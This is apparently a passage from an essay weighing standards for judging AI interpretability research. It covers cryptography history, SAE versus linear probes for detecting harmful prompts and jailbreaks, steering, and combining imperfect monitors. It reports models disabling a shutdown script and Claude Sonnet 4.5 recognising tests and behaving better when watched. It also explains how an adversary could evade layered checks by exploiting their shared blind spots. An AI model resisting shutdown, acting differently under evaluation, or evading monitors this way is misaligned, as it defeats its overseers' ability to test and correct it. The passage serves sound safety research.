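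*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes two contradictory paradigms in the field. Followers of the intrinsic paradigm believe that people can explain only models designed to be explained, while followers of the post-hoc paradigm believe that ordinary models can be explained after training, though with difficulty. Madsen and colleagues think neither has been fruitful, largely because each has taken the faithfulness of its explanations for granted. For example, attention scores once looked like a built-in explanation of which words a model was using. But earlier layers can mix information between words before the scores apply, so a high score on one word may reflect the content of another. Although Madsen and colleagues call both schools paradigms, the schools look much like Kuhn's early electricians because they disagree about what makes an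 explanation possible.

Adam Shai, another commenter, asked Sharkey what researchers should do differently depending on the answer, and Sharkey replied that he wasn't sure the question was very relevant to action. But the answer does affect the argument that the field deserves leniency because it is young. If the field's central concepts come from neuroscience, researchers have had since 1959 to validate them, and a defender can't claim that long history while also asking for the leniency due to a new field.

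### How cryptography gained its framework

Cryptographers have always worked against opponents, so their history is a better guide than Darwin's to how a field acquires protection in the security sense. For most of that history they had no framework. The Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter by an amount that depends on a repeating keyword, was reputed to be unbreakable for about three centuries. In 1863 Friedrich Kasiski published a general way to break it. The distances between repeated stretches of the coded text reveal the length of the keyword, and an analyst can then split the message into several simple ciphers and solve each by counting letters. Twenty years later Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This gave designers a standard, but they still had no way to prove that a cipher met it.

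Claude Shannon supplied a proof in a paper published in 1949. Suppose the message is a string of *n* bits and the key is another *n* bits, chosen at random and used only once. The sender flips each message bit wherever the key has a 1. For any message at all, exactly one of the 2^*n* possible keys produces the coded text that the opponent sees, so

P(coded text | message) = 2^−*n*

whatever the message is. The coded text therefore leaves every message exactly as probable as it was before, and no amount of computing power helps the opponent. But the key has to be as long as the message, and Shannon showed that no cipher with this guarantee can manage with fewer possible keys than possible messages.

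Ciphers with short keys were more practical but had no such proof, and analysts kept breaking them. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a system based on the puzzle of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total, which is hard in general. Adi Shamir broke the basic version in 1982 because the puzzles it generated had a special structure that made them easy to solve.

A different sort of proof made security arguments possible for practical systems. In 1979 Michael Rabin described a cipher in which the sender squares the message and keeps the remainder after dividing by *N*, the product of two secret primes. Suppose *N* is 77, or 7 × 11, and someone has a machine that breaks the cipher by finding square roots. They pick 10, whose square leaves a remainder of 23, and use the machine to find a number whose square leaves 23. Four numbers below 77 do: 10, 32, 45 and 67.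 The machine receives only the 23, so its answer can't depend on which of the four they picked, and half the time it will return 32 or 45. These differ from 10 by 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77, and by 35, which shares the factor 7. A few tries will almost certainly reveal the secret primes. Anyone who can break the cipher can therefore factor *N*, so if factoring very large numbers is infeasible, breaking the cipher is too.

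The proof covers only an opponent who sees coded messages. If the opponent can persuade the owner of the key to decode numbers the opponent chooses, the owner takes the machine's place and the answers reveal the primes. Cryptographers learned from cases like this to include the opponent's powers in the definition of security. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined security roughly as a game in which the opponent picks two messages, receives one of them in coded form, and has to say which it is. A cipher is secure if no opponent with feasible computing power can do noticeably better than guessing. Stricter versions of the game also let the opponent ask for other messages to be decoded.

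This definition came 99 years after Kerckhoffs's rule and 33 years after Shannon's paper. Analysts broke many ciphers in that time, and designers learned from the breaks what a definition of security had to include. Attacks remained important afterwards. The successor to the Data Encryption Standard has no proof like Rabin's, and people trust it because two decades of public attempts to break it have failed.

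Cryptographers had the advantage of always agreeing on what counted as a successful attack, because the analyst could read the message. Interpretability researchers have no list of a network's true mechanisms, so they can disagree about whether an attack has exposed a false explanation or merely a strange input. Planted ground truth is their closest equivalent to a readable message. Cryptographers could also replace a broken cipher with a new design, whereas someone who wants to explain an existing language model has to work with whatever training produced. Researchers in the intrinsic camp have more of this freedom. One of the new directions Madsen and colleagues propose is to design models so that people can easily measure the faithfulness of explanations, which resembles what cryptographers did.

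The history supports a limited version of the reply, since a field can still be learning during decades in which attackers keep breaking its methods. It gives less support to waiting for a protective paradigm, because cryptographers gained their framework by specifying exactly which opponent they meant to defeat. Interpretability researchers could start doing the same for individual methods now.

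### The young sciences that failed

Potts lists only sciences that overcame early ridicule. The same list would be available whether half of all dismissed fields eventually succeeded or only one in fifty. Estimating a young field's chances from history would require also counting the fields that deserved the ridicule, most of which people have forgotten.

Phrenology is an uncomfortable example because its founders, like interpretability researchers, assigned functions to the parts of a network. In the early nineteenth century, Franz Joseph Gall and his followers divided the brain into "organs" for traits such as benevolence and destructiveness, and claimed to measure them from the shape of the skull. If a gentle man had a large organ of destructiveness, a phrenologist could say that his benevolence held it in check. This protective belt could accommodate any observation and predicted very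 little. Phrenology failed, but its broader idea that different parts of the brain do different things turned out to be right.

The objection barely weakens Potts's own conclusion, which is only that people shouldn't dismiss a field out of hand. A one-in-fifty chance of success can justify funding research if success would be valuable enough, but not relying on the research before it has succeeded.

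### How long a field can be young

If a field's youth excuses its failures, its defenders can use the excuse every year. Lakatos's test has the same weakness. Paul Feyerabend objected that a degenerating programme may always recover, so without a time limit the test never gives anyone grounds to abandon it. Le Verrier's proposed planet Vulcan does not exist, but the hypothesis lasted 56 years before a better explanation replaced it, and some astronomers spent part of that time searching for the planet.

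Age alone is a poor guide, because people disagree about when interpretability began. Sharkey dates the mechanistic branch to about 2012, which makes it roughly 14 years old, but he notes that researchers were already studying the weights of a small network in 1986. Appealing to the field's youth is more persuasive when defenders say in advance what the field should achieve by a certain date and what would count as missing that goal. Amodei at least sets a date, 2027, for his goal of reliable detection. Potts hopes that interpretability will help with safety "in the long run", so no result in the next few years could count against that hope.

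### Opponents that adapt

The natural sciences on the defenders' lists studied things that didn't change to mislead researchers, such as Darwin's finches, but an AI system under pressure to pass inspection might. Potts thinks AI researchers have an easier job than biologists in other respects, since neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems" that people designed and built. But access to every number in a network doesn't help much if training has arranged those numbers to give the wrong impression.

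The difference shouldn't be exaggerated. A trained network doesn't change its parameters because somebody has fitted a probe to it. Adaptation begins when developers continue training against the probe's results, or when an outsider searches for inputs that defeat it. Penicillin kills bacteria by interfering with the construction of their cell walls, and that explanation is as true as it was in the 1940s, even though many bacteria now make an enzyme that destroys the drug. Similarly, a correct description of a network can remain correct after a tool built on it stops working. Adaptation therefore threatens claims that a method is useful or provides assurance much more than it threatens descriptions of the network.

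The defender who invoked Darwin also had an answer to this problem, based on how fragile a method's assumptions are. If a method works only when some quantity in the network is exactly zero, the slightest training pressure can defeat it. Many assumptions in physics are sturdier because they still hold for any system close enough to the original. A network would have to change a lot to escape a detector that relied on such an assumption, and inspectors could notice the change. The idea is attractive, but the defender did not identify a sturdy assumption of this kind for detecting deception. An ordinary probe reads a single direction, so it relies on the fragile kind.

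### Discoveries that anyone would have expected

Lakatos asked for novel predictions, but some of interpretability's best-known findings may have surprised few people outside the field. The same defender cited as progress the strong evidence that meaningful features exist in superposition. A critic replied that the evidence supported only two weaker claims, that a neuron does more than one thing and that a network represents more things than it has dimensions. The critic thought people would have predicted both without looking inside a model. The critic also suggested that interpretability researchers had themselves introduced the idea that each neuron has a single meaning, so refuting it mostly corrected their own mistake. Sharkey's history gives this some support, since neuroscientists had reported neurons with several roles, under the name "mixed selectivity", perhaps as early as 1998.

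A little probability theory shows why it matters how expected a result was. Observing a result multiplies the odds in favour of a theory by

P(result | theory) / P(result | rival view).

If the result already had a 95% chance under the rival view, the multiplier can be at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which barely changes the odds. If it had a 1% chance, the multiplier can be as high as 100. The return of Halley's comet impressed people because someone without Newton's theory had little reason to expect a comet around the end of 1758. According to the critic, the prediction that neurons would have several roles was closer to the 95% case.

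The defender's better example was the success of sparsity. Sparse autoencoders produce features that are much easier to understand than those from principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions along which activations vary most. The defender would have expected the standard technique to do better on the most important features, even if superposition was real. The critic agreed that sparse features are often easier to understand, but pointed out that each one covers a tiny fraction of what the model does, so the standard technique might explain more of the model for the same effort. By the critic's estimate, a model rebuilt from the explanations people have written from either kind of feature would perform about as well as one trained with approximately 0% of the original compute.

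The defender accepted that the overall score was negligible and that the success of sparsity might reflect what people find meaningful more than how networks compute. If researchers used a network's mechanisms to predict what it would do on an unfamiliar kind of input, and were right even though its past behaviour suggested otherwise, their success would be much harder to explain in that way.

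## The view that usefulness on real tasks is the measure

Predicting how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs is also an engineer's test of whether someone understands it. Stephen Casper, who argued for an engineering standard as a PhD student at MIT, told the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2023) that he sees interpretability as a way to find and fix faults in models. He agreed with the field's defenders that it was young and largely without a paradigm, but he thought it was time to move towards engineering, partly because researchers can tell more clearly whether they are making progress when they work on practical tasks.

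### Casper's three tests

Casper counts an interpretation as good to the extent that it is useful. He lists three things that a useful method can help someone do:

1. make new predictions about how a system will handle interesting inputs;
2. control what the system does by guiding changes to its insides;
3. get rid of the system altogether and use something else.

The last of these applies when researchers understand a network so well that they no longer need it. Suppose a network predicts which bridges need repair, and its mechanism turns out to be a short formula involving age and traffic. Engineers could then use the formula instead of the network.

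Casper compares kinds of evidence using the example of a neuron that seems to detect dogs. If a researcher generates the image that most excites the neuron and it looks something like a dog, that only suggests a hypothesis. Finding that the neuron is more active on photos of dogs is still too weak, Casper thinks, because such a neuron could be doing something much more complicated. He is satisfied only when removing the neuron changes the network's behaviour as the interpretation predicts. The sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues found does fairly well by this standard, since erasing it made a model much worse at classifying film reviews.

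To see how often researchers met the standard, Casper looked up every paper with "interpretability" in its title at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. He thought none of the four he found tested its method in a way an engineer would find very compelling. Four papers are a tiny sample, but he chose them by a fixed rule, so he could not have picked the worst. He also warned that judging explanations by intuition favours methods that explain simple mechanisms. When researchers publish only their best examples, he added, the field learns about a method's best case, but someone who wants reliable tools needs to know the average or worst case.

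Casper told Filan that the field needs a mixture of basic and applied research, but that most interpretability research in AI safety was aimed at basic understanding, which was risky if powerful AI might arrive soon. He also doubted that basic science would become useful by itself. He said people had been making similar promises since about 2017 without any particularly remarkable progress.

By this standard, an attack that fools an interpretability method counts against the method only if it interferes with a task people want the method to do. If someone uses the method to design an input that fools a network, the method has passed the prediction test, even though the network has failed.

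### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used to aim at near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which team members published in December 2025, explains why they stopped. They were disappointed by their own progress and that of others, and most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, such as long chains of reasoning and tool use. Newer models also gave them better things to study, because some of these models schemed or behaved differently when they were being tested.

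The team now starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and looks for a proxy task that measures progress towards it on today's models. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when people test them, the proxy task is to find a current model that does this and suppress the behaviour. A proxy is good if success would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception, so the team advises researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could mislead them.

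It also recommends "method minimalism", which means trying the simplest methods first and developing complicated ones only after these have failed. For projects driven by curiosity, it recommends that researchers set a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found.

One of the team's own investigations involved no interpretability in the usual sense, since the researchers did not examine any activations. They gave models maths problems to solve in a computer terminal and told them that they would be shut down when they asked for the next problem. Some models disabled the shutdown script, occasionally even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt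 to say that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation there. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted under the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

Google DeepMind's researchers used to think that examining a model's internals was inherently more rigorous than examining its words. They now think rigour comes from testing hypotheses and combining several sources of evidence, whichever methods are used.

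*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes judging research by how far it helps people make decisions outside interpretability. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues describe some successes, though they say these are a fairly small fraction of the literature. In one study, researchers estimated which training demonstrations were harming a robot's performance, and achieved state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data. In another, researchers extracted new chess concepts from a network, and human players were able to learn them.

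### Sparse autoencoders against a plain probe

The team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shows how this standard works in practice. For the first half of 2024, the team measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild a model's activations from a given number of features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a lower error would let anyone do. It then looked for a task where SAEs should have an advantage.

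In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, chose the task of detecting whether a user intends harm. A plain linear probe can use every activation, so it might learn accidental differences between harmful and harmless prompts in its training data. They expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to pick out the concepts that mattered, and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

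They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and tested them on 1,014 similar prompts and 3,850 from different sources. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wordings meant to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The prompts from different sources used other jailbreaks and innocent requests, including one to repeat the text in capitals.

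Smith and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and similar ones, and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using the best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe fitted that data and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had expected it to do better than the linear probe. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

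The SAE had discarded relevant information, which was part of the problem. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored only 0.0018 lower than the original probe on similar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers used the SAE they had trained further on chat data, the gap on unfamiliar prompts was 0.039.

SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated the two groups of prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. Smith and colleagues removed this clue before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

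Their results agree with a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025), which tested SAE probes where data were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled and found no consistent advantage over ordinary methods. Simple methods could also find accidental clues like the question mark. *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the researchers, who had wanted SAEs to win, were repeatedly fooled by promising SAE results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. Google DeepMind cites an exception, a study in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, but even there they did worse on English-only data.

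People disagree about how much these defeats reveal about SAEs. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE, one that split activations into understandable features and left nothing out, might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar data. Smith and colleagues acknowledged similar doubts about their original reasoning, since harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, and accidental clues may have SAE features of their own. A commenter pointed out that the model's nearest concept might differ slightly from the one people used to label the prompts, in which case the SAE would score worse for describing the model correctly. The commenter proposed using the features to predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request, which is closer to Casper's first test.

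The study is therefore better evidence of what SAEs are useful for than of whether their features are real. Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority because of several disappointments, including other groups' failures to use SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. Nanda (2025), who leads the team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs are pretty good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

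The linear probe's near-perfect score is no assurance either, since nobody had designed the jailbreaks in the final test to fool the probe.

### Steering a model that recognised its tests

Anthropic used interpretability when checking Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. According to Google DeepMind, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. A low score could therefore mean either that the model was safe or that it had recognised the tests.

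Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering to make the model less aware that it was in a test. They took a single pair of prompts. In Nanda's paraphrase, the first told the model that it was in a test, and the second told it that it was talking to a real user. The difference between the activations on the two prompts gave a direction *v*. During the tests, the researchers subtracted α*v* from the model's activations, where α sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

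This result meets Casper's second test, since the researchers used the model's internals to control it and learned something that the ordinary tests had hidden. They did so with a very incomplete understanding of the model. SAEs did no better than the single pair of prompts, despite years of work on them, and Nanda said that the ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer networks had been useless for this purpose.

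The 8% figure is hard to interpret because the direction *v* might include concepts related to bad behaviour as well as the concept of being tested. If so, steering could have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened but calls it an important possibility to check. It also reports that several other steering directions completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, one of the behaviours in question. Whether the model mentioned tests was evidently a poor guide to whether a direction had worked. Google DeepMind notes that researchers who chose a direction because it produced more misbehaviour would bias their measurement.

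It is also unclear whether steering was the best available method. In *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger says that researchers who steer models are often reluctant to compare their results with the strongest alternatives, such as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled models better than interpretability methods did. Google DeepMind replies that its case is unusual because fine-tuning a model to ignore the signs of a test would require realistic examples. Most easy ways of making them would fail, since the model can recognise text written by another language model. This argument is plausible, but Google DeepMind offers no comparison to confirm it.

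Whatever the exact rate, the episode shows that a weak method can be useful when the alternative no longer works. The method helped Anthropic doubt a clean result. A rate that stayed at 0% under steering would have been much weaker evidence of safety, because the steering might have failed.

### An isolated demand for rigour

The 0% score seems to support the argument that developers must look inside a model because its behaviour can deceive them. Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In 2025 he wrote that this belief might rest on an isolated demand for rigour, one that holds behavioural evidence to a strict standard but not interpretability. He agreed that a deceptive model could fake its behaviour, but said that people who argued this way overlooked equally deep problems with interpretability. Its tools make errors, researchers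 have no known correct answers to check results against, and models seem to contain a long tail of messy rules of thumb alongside their cleaner mechanisms. He guessed that deception would be among the cleaner mechanisms but couldn't be sure.

Nanda aimed this charge at people who expected too much of interpretability, but it also applies to some who dismiss the field. A critic who rejects probes because an opponent can fool them has to reject ordinary behavioural tests for the same reason. If the critic still uses those tests because they catch some faults, the same reason supports using probes. This doesn't make either method more reliable. Nanda doubted that current research would lead, by any route, to highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems, and he suggested that "highly reliable" might mean roughly a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

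He recommended combining imperfect methods. Developers can read a model's written reasoning, edit that reasoning so that the model believes it has ruled out being tested, or put the same question to many copies of the model and look for inconsistent answers. Interpretability can add another check, which helps even if it is no more accurate than the others, as long as its errors are different.

FAR.AI's plan to combine several kinds of check depended on the same condition. Two checks that each miss 20% of dangerous cases together miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% if their misses are independent, and 20% if they miss the same cases. In general, if the second check misses a fraction *q* of the cases the first misses, together they miss 0.2*q* of all dangerous cases.

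Nanda suggested running cheap probes first and using a more expensive check, such as a language model reading the written reasoning, only when a probe raises the alarm. This saves money and reduces false alarms, but a dangerous case has to trigger both checks before anyone acts on it. If each check misses 20% of dangerous cases, and *q* is the chance that one check misses a case the other has missed, the combined miss rate is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2*q*, which is never lower than the 0.2 of a single check.

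| Cases missed by the first check that the second also misses | Missed if either alarm is enough | Missed if the second check runs only after the first raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 4% | 36% |
| 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 100% (identical blind spots) | 20% | 20% |

Developers who use probes in this way can set a very low threshold for raising the alarm. If the probe missed only 1% of dangerous cases and the second check independently missed 20%, the two in sequence would still miss 20.8%. Running both checks on everything and acting on either alarm misses far fewer cases, but costs more and raises more false alarms. Two independent checks that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless cases would together flag 9.75%.

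All these figures hold only if dangerous cases arrive at random, but an opponent who can work out what the checks have in common will choose cases that both miss. If both miss anything in an obscure language, for example, the opponent can write every request in that language, and the joint miss rate on those requests is 100%. The 4% figure applies to ordinary use, so estimating protection against an opponent requires searching for dangerous cases that pass both checks.

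### Whether metrics crowd out understanding

A critic of the pragmatic programme argued in 2026 that it traps interpretability by rewarding useful methods whether or not they describe the model correctly. The critic wrote that researchers have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals while competing with methods that don't require it. In the critic's account, projects survive if they improve a number, whether or not anybody learns anything, and people eventually treat that improvement as the only form of progress.

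The critic's example was a technique in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The technique's developers warned that the descriptions could include things the activations do not contain, and that nobody could tell which part of an activation led to which part of a description. Someone might find the descriptions useful for monitoring and still have no evidence that they were true.

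Google DeepMind replies that a proxy task can test understanding directly. It counts testing any falsifiable prediction that follows from an explanation, such as the effect of a small change to a prompt, and trying to discover a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. The shutdown study qualifies because its explanation predicted which instruction would work. Orgad and colleagues add that practical tests can guard against mistaken explanations, because an explanation is less likely to be an artefact of one analysis if acting on it changes a model's behaviour as expected.

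This reply works if researchers distinguish tasks that test a tool, such as building a better lie detector, from tasks that test an explanation, such as making a surprising prediction and checking whether it comes true. A team willing to drop an explanation whenever a simpler tool scores better is choosing tools, even if it describes its work differently. Lindsey's team, whose results Google DeepMind admires, follows its curiosity for longer. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a finished idea but not particularly helpful along the way. In one project, his colleagues explored for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in a model's activations that seemed to represent its character as an assistant. Google DeepMind thinks this freedom suits a team with exceptional judgement and early access to new models, and expects many other researchers to have neither.

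### When a simple method wins for now

A simple baseline can also outperform interpretability methods on current tasks even if understanding will matter more for future tasks. This objection is more specific than the general appeal to Darwin because it concerns how usefulness grows with understanding.

In the online dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant argued that explanations might need to be almost complete to help with the hardest safety problems. The participant roughly estimated that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would perform no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. An explanation that captured 90% might cover only abilities that much weaker models already have, and omit the ones that make the newer model dangerous. Another participant replied that the important differences might be concentrated in a few places, which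 researchers could study without explaining everything else. For comparison, one of the field's most thorough explanations, of a single attention head in the smallest GPT-2, captured 77% of the head's effect on performance, or 30–40% in a stricter version.

Marks takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. If he is right, repeated losses to simple baselines are evidence against the field. But if explanations become useful only when they are nearly complete, even a field that will eventually succeed would lose to those baselines today, so the losses are weak evidence about whether it will succeed. Anyone who believes this needs some other sign of progress, such as a rising share of performance explained.

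Marks also thinks it matters what kind of method beats an SAE. If an ordinary method does, he thinks people should conclude that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than they had believed. If another interpretability method does, the credit goes to a different part of the field. He counts a linear probe as an ordinary method when researchers use it only to classify things and don't study the direction it finds. By that rule, Smith and colleagues' result is a success for machine learning but does little for interpretability.

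Some researchers who accept the need for baselines have begun to look for problems where the usual alternatives can't work. *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* recommends problems that standard machine learning is structurally unable to handle, but concedes that, outside research, people should usually try to get better data first. In one project that Google DeepMind supervised, every training example contained a misleading cue, so no selection of the data could teach the model to ignore it. The researchers instead erased the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

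Finding such problems has proved difficult. Marks and his colleagues used SAE features to stop a classifier of people's biographies from relying on gender, without any data labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks concluded that the task was easier than he had thought, and he became less confident that his method would work on harder ones. He still believed it could solve problems that almost no other technique had a chance of solving.

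The shutdown study shows how a baseline might stop working. Reading Gemini's written reasoning was quick and effective, but it required a model that reasons in words. Google DeepMind considers it extremely important to detect deception in models that would reason in lists of numbers. But it is too unsure what those models will look like to study the problem productively now, so it would rather wait for better examples. If such models become common before anyone has a good way to read their reasoning, developers will have no replacement for their simplest method.

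To reduce this risk, the sceptic in the dialogue supported an "industrial policy" for mechanistic interpretability, under which funders would subsidise promising methods that can't yet compete, as governments sometimes subsidise new industries. But the sceptic still wanted a final comparison with other methods to decide whether the investment had been worthwhile. Researchers can make that comparison fairer by saying, when the subsidy begins, which task the method must eventually do and which baseline it must beat.

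## The view that findings must first pass ordinary scientific tests

A method can beat every baseline on a task even if nobody knows whether its explanations are true. Some researchers therefore want interpretability findings to pass ordinary scientific tests before anyone debates their usefulness or resistance to attack. An experiment should be able to show that a claim is wrong, and the method behind the claim should not report the same finding where there is nothing to find. These researchers consider it premature to ask whether a method can withstand an attacker if it still misleads people without one.

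### Hypotheses that could turn out to be false

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too much on intuition. A heatmap that highlights a cat's ears gives people a strong feeling that they know why a network recognised the cat, whether or not the map is faithful. Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to be more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it seems.

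They recommend stating hypotheses that could fail, and they show how to improve one in steps. No experiment could refute the claim that neurons that respond to particular features are the "foundation" of how networks function, because nobody has said what "foundation" means. The claim that such neurons should exist if they are important is testable but weak, since they could exist by chance or do nothing. A better hypothesis predicts that removing them will lower the network's accuracy. The best version predicts that removing neurons that respond to curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how strongly each neuron responds. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network represents curves as a direction across many neurons, in which case erasing that direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

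The sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found in 2017 classified reviews well, but Leavitt and Morcos cite a later study in which removing it had little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment. Leavitt and Morcos note that removal is a limited test, because other neurons may carry the same information. In their own experiments, they instead penalised networks during training for having neurons that responded very differently to different classes. The networks mostly did not need such neurons, and some performed better with fewer of them.

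Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want claims to be reproducible and predictive as well as falsifiable. They imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. It chooses the masculine, and a particular neuron seems to cause this. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be detecting either doctors or men. Repeating the experiment can't show which, but only detecting doctors would mean that the model is biased. To find out, a researcher needs a new sentence for which the two explanations predict different results.

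Lee and colleagues score four families of methods. One is the concept bottleneck model, a network that must estimate concepts named by experts, such as visible signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, before it answers.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention scores | No | No | No |
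| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all three standards. SAEs do badly on reproducibility partly because their features depend on the text used to train them. One feature associated with refusing requests, found using text in chat format, did not carry over to ordinary web text. The scores are judgements rather than measurements, and each covers a whole family of methods, so they can't be used to determine whether a particular finding is sound. A reproducible finding can still be an artefact of the method.

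### Choosing between explanations that fit

Two research teams gave contradictory explanations of how a network performs the same algorithmic task, and both seemed valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use this case in *Evaluating Explanations* to argue that the field needs agreed reasons for preferring one explanation to another. At a minimum, they say, a valid mechanistic explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a causal chain step by step and make testable predictions.

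To choose between valid explanations, they propose a list of explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take these from Kuhn and other philosophers of science, and consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important. Fruitfulness is the probability an explanation gives to observations that nobody had made when it was proposed, so it is close to Lakatos's demand for novel predictions.

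An explanation is hard to vary if small changes only make it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a score for an explanation *E*,

log P(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*),

where *k* measures complexity, and call *E* hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score. Suppose both terms are in bits, and a researcher adds a 10-bit exception to an explanation to cover some awkward results. If the exception improves the fit by only 4 bits, the score falls by 6, and the exception is not worth having. If it improves the fit by 30 bits, the score rises by 20, which shows that the original explanation was easy to improve.

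SAEs do poorly on this virtue. Some of their features barely affect what the network does next, so researchers could change those features without noticeably changing the network's behaviour. Researchers also tend to enlarge the dictionary without clear justification, which makes it easier to fit almost anything. Circuits have a different weakness, since researchers usually explain them one at a time and seldom look for principles that govern which circuits a network will contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved.

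People who hold this view are most hopeful about compact proofs, a way of grading explanations that doesn't require a list of the network's true mechanisms. A researcher turns the explanation into a program that proves a minimum level of accuracy for the network on a specified range of inputs. Running the network on every input would give the exact accuracy but take an enormous amount of computation. A faithful explanation lets the program take shortcuts and still prove a minimum close to the true accuracy. With a poor explanation, the program either proves only a weak minimum or takes much longer. Nobody yet knows how to get informative proofs for much larger models.

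The virtues can also conflict. A more accurate explanation is often more complicated, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that researchers in the field haven't agreed on how to measure simplicity. Two researchers could accept the whole list and still rank the same explanations differently.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. The standard analysis of the time indicated that activity in parts of its brain predicted the emotional situations.

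The mistake was failing to correct for multiple comparisons. A brain scan divides the brain into many small cubes, and the analysis tests each one separately. Scientists often call a result significant if chance alone would produce it no more than 5% of the time. If they run 1,000 tests at this level and there is nothing to find, they should expect about 50 false positives. Even with 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

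False positives remain a problem when some effects are real. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 effects exist and the test detects 80% of them. The scientists will find 80 real effects, along with 45 false ones from the other 900 tests, so 36% of their discoveries will be wrong. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 tests, lowering the threshold from 5% to 0.005% keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, but it also means missing more of the real effects.

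Interpretability researchers run many comparisons too. SAEs often have tens of thousands of features. Someone who tests 20,000 of them for a link with deception at the 5% significance level should expect about 1,000 matches even if no feature is related to it.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a problem like the one in the dead salmon study, because many of its methods give plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are random. They think a statistical correction wouldn't be enough to fix this, because many questions in interpretability are non-identifiable, which means that the available evidence fits several incompatible answers. Suppose a network can reach its answer by either of two parallel routes. A circuit containing either route alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and if a researcher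 removes one route, the other takes over and the behaviour may not change. Repeating these tests on more inputs won't show which circuit is the right explanation, because the question wrongly assumes that there is only one.

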